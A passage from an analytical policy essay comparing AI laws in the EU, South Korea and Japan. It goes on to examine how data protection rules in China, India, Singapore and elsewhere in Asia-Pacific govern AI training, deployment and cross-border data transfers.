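| Guessing applicants' emotions from interview videos | No ban | No ban | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
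| Largest fine for breaching the main duties | 30 million won (about $21,000) | None | €30 million |
| Start of the main duties | January 2026, without fines for at least a year | June 2025 | December 2027 |

The European figure comes from Article 99 of the EU Act, which sets the maximum fine for breaches of high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For this company, 3% is €30 million, or roughly $35 million. That is about 1,700 times the Korean maximum, which is less than 0.002% of the company's turnover. If the tool also guessed applicants' emotions, the EU maximum would be 7%, or €70 million. FPF APAC called South Korea's approach to enforcement "moderate", but the maximum fine seems too small to fit that description for a company of this size.

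Maximum fines can mislead because regulators rarely impose them, and for now the dates matter more. In December 2026, the company could sell its biased tool in all three places without risking a fine for the bias itself under any of these AI laws. Until that changes, applicants have to rely on data protection law and older laws against discrimination.

### Shared aims and the "innovation-first" trend

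FPF APAC concluded that the EU, South Korean and Japanese AI laws share the same aims but pursue them differently. All three refer, explicitly or implicitly, to transparency, fairness, accountability, safety and a focus on people, which the OECD and the G7 had already endorsed. The EU relies on detailed regulation, South Korea on targeted duties, and Japan on softer rules that build on voluntary guidelines.

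This accurately describes the general principles, but almost nobody opposes fairness or safety. FPF APAC's own post says that Japan's main goal is economic growth, while the EU's is to protect rights, health and safety. The EU's ban on guessing job applicants' emotions is also more than a difference of method, because the EU has decided that employers should not do this at all, however well they document it, and the other two governments have not.

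FPF APAC also warned of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies develop AI wherever the rules are lightest. It added that companies might do the opposite if customers came to see compliance with EU law as a mark of trust, and that data, computing power and talent also affect where companies invest. It gave no example of a company that had moved. The risk seems smaller for finished products than for research, because the Korean and EU laws cover products offered in their markets even if they were developed elsewhere. The Singapore company could not escape its Korean duties by moving its engineers to Tokyo, but it could launch in Japan first and keep the product out of South Korea.

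The post's boldest claim is that Asia-Pacific "is starting a trend in innovation-first AI regulation" in contrast to the EU's model. Two laws are weak evidence of a regional trend, and the Korean one doesn't fit it well. FPF APAC itself described the Korean law as a "middle course" with "EU-style regulations" for high-impact systems. Its requirements to explain decisions, arrange human oversight and keep records are binding, even if the fine for neglecting them is small.

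Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025 and in force since March 2026, sorts systems into high, medium and low risk. It sets requirements for high-risk systems and prohibits some uses of AI. Although it also includes support for the industry, it is closer to the EU's model than South Korea's law is.

The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim, that Asian governments combine regulation with a lot of promotion and are slow to punish. Korean lawmakers say that 80–90% of their Act is about promoting the industry, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Seungmin Helen Lee's (2026) overview for the Stimson Center. Later amendments have mostly promoted the industry too. Since July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when they buy, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), though the same package included help for people whom AI might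 leave behind. In October, another amendment required publicly funded projects to share their training data, according to *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화* (이, 2026).

It is unclear whether Lee believes in the trend. At his July 2025 workshop, he compared developments in South Korea, Japan and Vietnam with those in the EU, the United States and Latin America, according to the interns' account published by the Future of Privacy Forum. The interns recorded his topics but not his conclusions, and he spoke five months before Vietnam passed its AI law. The hiring example somewhat supports the warning in his earlier article with Paulger that fragmented rules complicate compliance. But the company could use much of the same work on risk, oversight and records in both Seoul and Berlin, so the extra cost may be smaller than three separate laws suggest.

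### Criticism and the Korean law's first year

Critics have attacked the Korean Act from both sides. ITIF broadly approved of its national strategy and industrial support but called its regulation blunt. It argued that the definition of an AI system is so broad that it might include a statistical model in a spreadsheet. It also noted that watermarks are easy to remove, and that users who learn to trust labels may be misled by unlabelled content from abroad. ITIF objected to the compute threshold on the grounds that the amount of computation used in training doesn't show how a model is used, and that small later adjustments can make a model much more powerful.

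ITIF also argued that the duties on high-impact AI reward paperwork. It wanted ministries to set measurable outcomes instead, and the national AI safety institute to test systems after release. This is its most convincing point, because the hiring company could write a perfect risk plan while its tool kept marking women down. But someone would have to decide how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable, which the first version of AI Verify also left open.

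Some of ITIF's other arguments are weaker. It wanted to remove every mandatory disclosure in the article on transparency, which would also end the duty to tell users that a product runs on AI, even though that duty doesn't depend on watermarks. ITIF also objected that only foreign companies must appoint a representative, but a domestic company already has an address where the ministry can find it.

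Korean civil society groups think the Act is too weak. Byoung-il Oh, president of the digital rights group Jinbonet, set out their case in an article for APC, an international network of such groups. Oh objected that the Act bans nothing, defines high-impact AI narrowly, imposes inadequate penalties and exempts defence and national security. Oh also asked how job seekers could recognise bias in recruitment software and raise concerns about it.

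The Act doesn't resolve that question well. It distinguishes "users", who receive an AI product or service, from "affected persons", whose lives, safety or rights the product significantly affects. In the hiring example, the user is most obviously the employer, and the woman the tool rejects is an affected person. The Act requires notice to users, so she may never learn that software ranked her. Even if she does, Oh points out, the Act gives affected persons no remedy. ITIF's better tests might catch the bias, but they wouldn't give her a way to challenge the decision.

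The size of the fine is also a problem. Helen Lee argues that 30 million won means little to most medium and large companies, and recommends phasing in higher penalties. Because the cap is the same for every company, it could be harshest on the smallest. A start-up with revenue of 300 million won could lose a tenth of it. In a December 2025 survey she cites, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply.

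The government published a first draft of the implementing decree in September 2025 and a revised one in November, when it promised companies at least a year without fines. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, as planned. By late September the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact AI, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Companies may use an invisible watermark, but they must then also tell people at least once, in words or speech, that AI made the content. Critics say this leaves companies little reason to use one.

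FPF APAC noted in 2025 that the Act gave developers and deployers the same duties, and wondered whether the decree would separate them. Legislators are now trying to separate those duties. One of nine amendment bills introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026 would require developers to add machine-readable marks and service providers to add visible ones, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. Another would extend the high-impact AI category to systems that assign work to employees or manage them after hiring.

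ITIF had also warned against letting a central committee dictate rules to ministries that know their own sectors better. In November 2026, the vice-chair of South Korea's national AI strategy committee said the committee would set a direction for ministries to follow when they write AI-related laws, with the AI Basic Act at the centre (조, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*). He said this would make the law more predictable for companies.

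Companies still lack clear criteria for high-impact AI. Under the draft decree, the ministry would consider how widely a system is used and how severe and frequent its risks are, which leaves a lot to judgement. The ministry is revising its guidelines and aims to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of the year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] "AI 늦출 여유 없다"…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The promised year without fines also ends in January. Unless the government extends it, a delay to the guidelines could expose companies to fines before they know whether their systems count as high-impact.

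## Data protection law as a rulebook for AI in China, India and the wider region

Data protection law gives the woman whom the hiring tool rejected in Seoul some rights that the AI Basic Act does not. She can ask to see the personal data that the employer holds about her and ask for it to be corrected or erased. Much of FPF APAC's work on AI starts from the claim that data protection law already governs AI systems that use personal data, even in countries with no AI statute.

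According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Lee discussed in a July 2025 workshop talk how rules on consent, individual rights and data breaches affect AI, and how authorities in Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong had issued guidance. The interns who wrote up the workshop concluded that AI governance in the region is "neither unguided nor ungoverned", but their account is too short to show how far Lee thinks data protection law applies to AI.

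*Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific* (Paulger, 2024), which Lee reviewed but did not write, sets out the full argument. It covers Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. All five have a data protection law and an authority to enforce it, and developers commonly train generative AI on personal data. The best evidence is that data protection authorities in Italy, Japan and South Korea all issued decisions in 2023 about OpenAI's handling of personal data in ChatGPT, before any of the three countries had an AI statute in force.

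### From training data to deployed chatbot

Suppose a company trains a customer-service chatbot on scraped (automatically copied) web pages, users' questions and old customer records. It needs a legal basis, such as consent, for using the personal data in each source.

Consent is workable for the users' questions because the company can ask the users for it. The decisions on OpenAI stressed informed consent and a way to opt out. The original consent for the customer records may cover training if training is close enough to the purpose customers first agreed to. Otherwise the company must ask for consent again, find another legal basis or anonymise the records.

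The company cannot rely on consent for the scraped pages because, as Paulger pointed out, it cannot identify everyone who appears in them and has no contact details for most of the people it could identify. The alternatives to consent differed widely in May 2024.

| | Scraped personal data | Scraped sensitive data, such as health details |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No special exemption; collection must be necessary, lawful and fair | Consent |
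| China | Reasonable use of public data, unless the person refuses or it may significantly affect their rights | Consent |
| Japan | No consent by default, but the company must specify its purpose | Consent, with exceptions for some public data and joint academic research |
| Singapore | No consent for publicly available data | Same rule |
| South Korea | Legitimate interests that clearly outweigh the person's rights | Consent |

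A company that scrapes the web will almost certainly collect some sensitive data, so in Australia, China and South Korea it would need consent that it has no practical way to get. If authorities strictly enforced this requirement, few large language models would be lawful there.

Individual rights cause a similar difficulty after launch. All five laws let people see and correct their data, and the laws in China, Japan and South Korea also let them have it erased. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely stated that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery. A company can correct such an error in a database, but a language model predicts likely words and may have no single record to correct.

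Breach rules apply because models sometimes memorise and repeat parts of their training data. If the chatbot disclosed a customer's medical history, the company might have to notify Singapore's PDPC within three days of deciding that the leak was likely to cause significant harm. Under Korean guidelines, companies should report breaches involving sensitive data within 72 hours. The company may also have to warn the people affected, which is hard if it scraped their details from a website and has never dealt with them.

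### The five-country study

FPF APAC began the study in April 2023. Paulger compared government documents and existing laws, and the office held two roundtables that year with regulators, companies, academics and civil society groups. The study left out copyright, competition and employment, so it doesn't cover every law our chatbot developer would face.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Report Examines Generative AI Governance Frameworks Across the Asia-Pacific Region* (2024) listed "five areas of consensus". In the study, these are risks that policymakers in all five places had identified: factual errors, lack of transparency, inappropriate use of personal data, malicious use, and bias. This consensus is limited, because governments can agree that bias is a problem but disagree about what counts as bias or who should fix it. The agreement on remedies is more useful. Policymakers in all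 five places wanted organisations to have internal AI policies and publish documentation about their systems, and those in at least four recommended impact assessments and security testing.

Paulger warned that rules could still fragment between countries and among regulators within one country. This could bring the business costs that he and Lee later warned of in the *Korea IT Times*, and leave people with uneven protection. He did not estimate the costs, but the problem is plausible because, as the table above shows, a company needs a different justification for using the same dataset in almost every jurisdiction.

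Lee endorsed the warning at the launch, saying that the region was at "an inflection point" and that the report reflected "the need to harmonize the regulatory fragmentation". Harmonising usually means making rules more alike, which requires more from governments than interoperability does. The study called for "alignment and interoperability", and one sentence in a press release is weak evidence that Lee wants identical laws.

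### China's binding rules

In 2024, China was the only one of the five with binding rules specifically for generative AI. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, let users turn off personalised recommendations. Companies whose services could sway public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

Rules on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media, followed in January 2023. Providers must verify users' identities and label content that might mislead people. If a service can edit someone's face or voice, the provider must notify that person and get their consent.

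The Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in China, including those from abroad. They build data protection law into China's AI rules by requiring developers to use lawful training data and to have consent or another legal basis for any personal data in it.

In the guest post that Lee edited, Sun and Zeng showed that the final Measures were less strict than the draft. The draft required providers to ensure that training data was accurate, while the final text requires "effective measures" to improve it. The regulator also dropped a set of fines and a ban on profiling users from what they type. But the final text lets inspectors demand the training data and algorithms themselves, while the draft required only descriptions of them.

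A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 sets numerical thresholds, which the first version of AI Verify lacked. Developers must reject a data source if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, and users must be able to opt out, in four clicks or fewer, of having their inputs used for training. But the standard's list of risks includes content that violates "the core values of socialism". A developer could satisfy that part of the standard by censoring such content more effectively, so meeting precise thresholds does not prove that a system is safe in the sense other countries mean.

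Since September 2025, China has also required providers to put visible and embedded labels on AI-generated content. Its amended Cybersecurity Law, which includes a new article on AI, took effect in January 2026.

### South Korea's two regulators

South Korea is the hardest case for the claim about data protection law because it now also has an AI statute. The Act puts the science ministry in charge, but the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection authority, was already regulating AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis, to which Lee contributed, described the commission as a second regulator in practice, alongside the ministry.

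The commission did not need an AI statute to keep a major AI product from new users. In February 2025, almost a year before the Act took effect, it announced a suspension of new downloads of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, over possible breaches of data protection law. Downloads resumed in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy.

The commission's plans for 2025 also included inspecting AI agents and reviewing how AI tools for human resources use personal data. The hiring company could therefore face both regulators. The ministry would ask whether it had a risk plan and human oversight, while the commission would ask whether it was allowed to train on past applicants' interviews. There is a reasonable case for asking both questions, but the duties could conflict. To test whether its tool marks women down, the company needs to know applicants' sex, but data protection law requires it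 to collect as little personal data as possible.

Even the rules on local representatives differ. The AI Basic Act's rule applies to companies without a Korean office. Under a 2025 amendment to the data protection law, foreign companies that already have a Korean business unit must use that unit as their representative or risk a fine of up to 20 million won.

### Wider legal bases for training

On a conference panel in July 2025, Lee said regulators in Japan and South Korea were considering more legal bases for using personal data, to give developers more training data. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary does not record whether he supported the changes.

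A Korean bill would let companies reuse personal data for AI development if they met five conditions:

- Anonymising or pseudonymising the data would make it difficult to use for the purpose.
- The company has suitable technical, administrative and physical safeguards.
- The project serves an aim such as the public interest, protecting people or promoting AI innovation.
- The risk of harm to people is minimal.
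- The commission has confirmed that the company meets the other four conditions.

The condition on aims would exclude few applicants, since almost any AI company can claim to promote innovation. Most of the protection would come from the commission's review, so the bill would make the commission more important as an AI regulator. If thousands of companies applied, the commission would need many more staff or would have to approve projects quickly.

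Japan's data protection authority proposed in 2025 to drop some consent requirements for companies that use data only to produce statistics, which it considered to include some AI development. Neither country had adopted its proposal when Lee spoke, so companies had no new permission to use data. Under both proposals, data protection law would still govern AI training, but individuals would have less power to refuse the use of their data.

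### Singapore's 2026 guidelines

Singapore's data protection law already had several alternatives to consent. On 20 July 2026, after a month of consultation, the PDPC published guidelines on how these alternatives apply to generative AI. Baker McKenzie (2026) explained that the guidelines are advisory but interpret binding duties.

Developers in Singapore may scrape publicly available personal data without consent, but they must assess whether pages behind a paywall or registration barrier still count as public, according to IDM's *Singapore Clarifies When AI Can Scrape Personal Data* (2026). Companies that want to train on their own users' data should first consider whether an exception applies, such as the one for business improvement. If none does, they need consent, and a vague notice about "new product development" is no longer enough for large-scale training. They must explain which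 data they will use, how they will train on it and what the model does. They also may not require people to agree to training as a condition of service, beyond what is reasonable to provide that service.

In *Singapore sets AI-specific privacy guidelines but avoids prescribed rules*, Chng (2026) described the notice as a general requirement for organisations that train on personal data. Baker McKenzie's narrower reading matters because a company that relies on an exception doesn't have to give notice. Chng also reported that the PDPC wants notices because models might expose sensitive information and removing data after training can be difficult. Both reasons apply equally to scraped data, yet a bank may notify its customers without notifying people whose old blog posts are in the same dataset.

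Still, the guidelines explain how data protection law applies specifically to generative AI, as the 2024 study had recommended. At that time, only the Japanese and Korean authorities, among the five, had issued such guidance.

### India's Act and AI advisories

India would be the clearest test of FPF APAC's claim, since its government does not plan a standalone AI law. India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and in 2025 the government issued the rules needed to apply it. Kazia and Kittane (2026) explained in *Building AI strategies according to India’s new data framework* that the Act is taking effect in three phases and will be fully in force by May 2027. Most of the duties on companies come in the last phase, so the law that should fill the gap is largely not yet binding.

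The Future of Privacy Forum's main analysis of the Act, *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI*, predates the rules. It found that the Act depends heavily on consent and has no general legitimate-interests basis for processing data. But the Act doesn't apply at all to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. Singapore's exemption is narrower because it removes the need for consent but leaves other duties in place.

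The Act therefore treats a post differently depending on who wrote it. If a woman in Mumbai writes about her illness on a public page, the Act doesn't apply to an Indian developer training on the post, but it does if her friend writes the same thing about her. A foreign developer that offers nothing to people in India could use both posts freely, because the Act covers processing abroad only when it relates to offering goods or services in India. FPF also noted an exemption for research, but it was unclear whether private companies could use it.

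The government has also tried to steer AI through advisories. In March 2024 the IT ministry told platforms to get its permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users, then dropped that requirement two weeks later. FPF's analysis does not discuss the advisories, although they show how abruptly policy can change without a statute. Lee is one of three editors of the analysis, which is too small a role to attribute its conclusions to him. His own recorded remarks from 2025 on AI and data protection concern other countries.

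### Moving data across borders

A developer that collects personal data in Bangkok and trains a model on it in Singapore must also comply with Thai rules on sending that data abroad. At a Tokyo symposium in November 2024, Lee presented his office's report on the priorities of ten Asia-Pacific data protection authorities. Nine prioritized cybersecurity and breaches, eight cross-border transfers and seven AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Insights from the Second Japan Privacy Symposium*.

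The ASEAN Model Contractual Clauses are standard data protection terms that a sender and a recipient of data can put in their contract. At the same symposium, the chairman of Thailand's authority said that it had adopted both these clauses and the EU's standard ones in its subordinate laws. This is a stronger form of interoperability than the AI Verify crosswalks, because a regulator has agreed to recognise the foreign terms.

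In July 2025 Lee moderated a panel on cross-border data transfers. Emily Hancock of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said governments restrict transfers because they increasingly treat data as a matter of national security. Yeong Zee Kin was more hopeful, arguing that economic integration in ASEAN favours business-friendly transfers and that regulators often relax their rules once local companies expand abroad. Arianne Jimenez of Meta urged businesses to tell regulators about their difficulties, and said small companies struggle most with the differing rules.

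The panel hoped that the benefits of transfers, including more diverse training data, would persuade governments to cooperate. But two of the three panellists worked for multinational technology companies, and none represented a government that restricts transfers. If Hancock is right about national security, evidence of commercial benefits may not persuade those governments much.

### Harms that involve no personal data

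The main objection to relying on data protection law is that AI can do serious harm without using anyone's personal data. In his own study, Paulger accepts that not every generative AI system processes personal data, and he lists models trained on chemistry, climate data and protein structures. Ashkan Soltani, then head of California's privacy regulator, therefore overstated the link when he said at the Tokyo symposium that "there is no AI without PI" (personal information).

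Of the study's five shared risks, only the misuse of personal data falls squarely within data protection law. The law covers false statements about people, such as a mayor, so it doesn't reach false statements about a medicine. It can require a company to explain how it uses people's data, but not necessarily what its model can do.

It is harder to say whether data protection law covers bias. Paulger wrote that discriminatory output "would certainly contravene the principle of fairness in data protection". This is plausible when a hiring tool scores a particular woman, but much less so when a chatbot produces an insulting stereotype about women in general, because the output concerns no identifiable person. He also says that Singapore's data protection law doesn't expressly contain a fairness principle.

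FPF APAC can reasonably reply that data protection law was never supposed to work alone. The study calls it one of the main sources of binding duties and lists others, including consumer protection, negligence, defamation and criminal law. That answers the objection to the narrow claim, but many of these laws apply after the harm is done. Under computer crime law, the police can prosecute someone who uses a model to write malware, but a data protection authority generally has no power to make the developer test for that ability before release.
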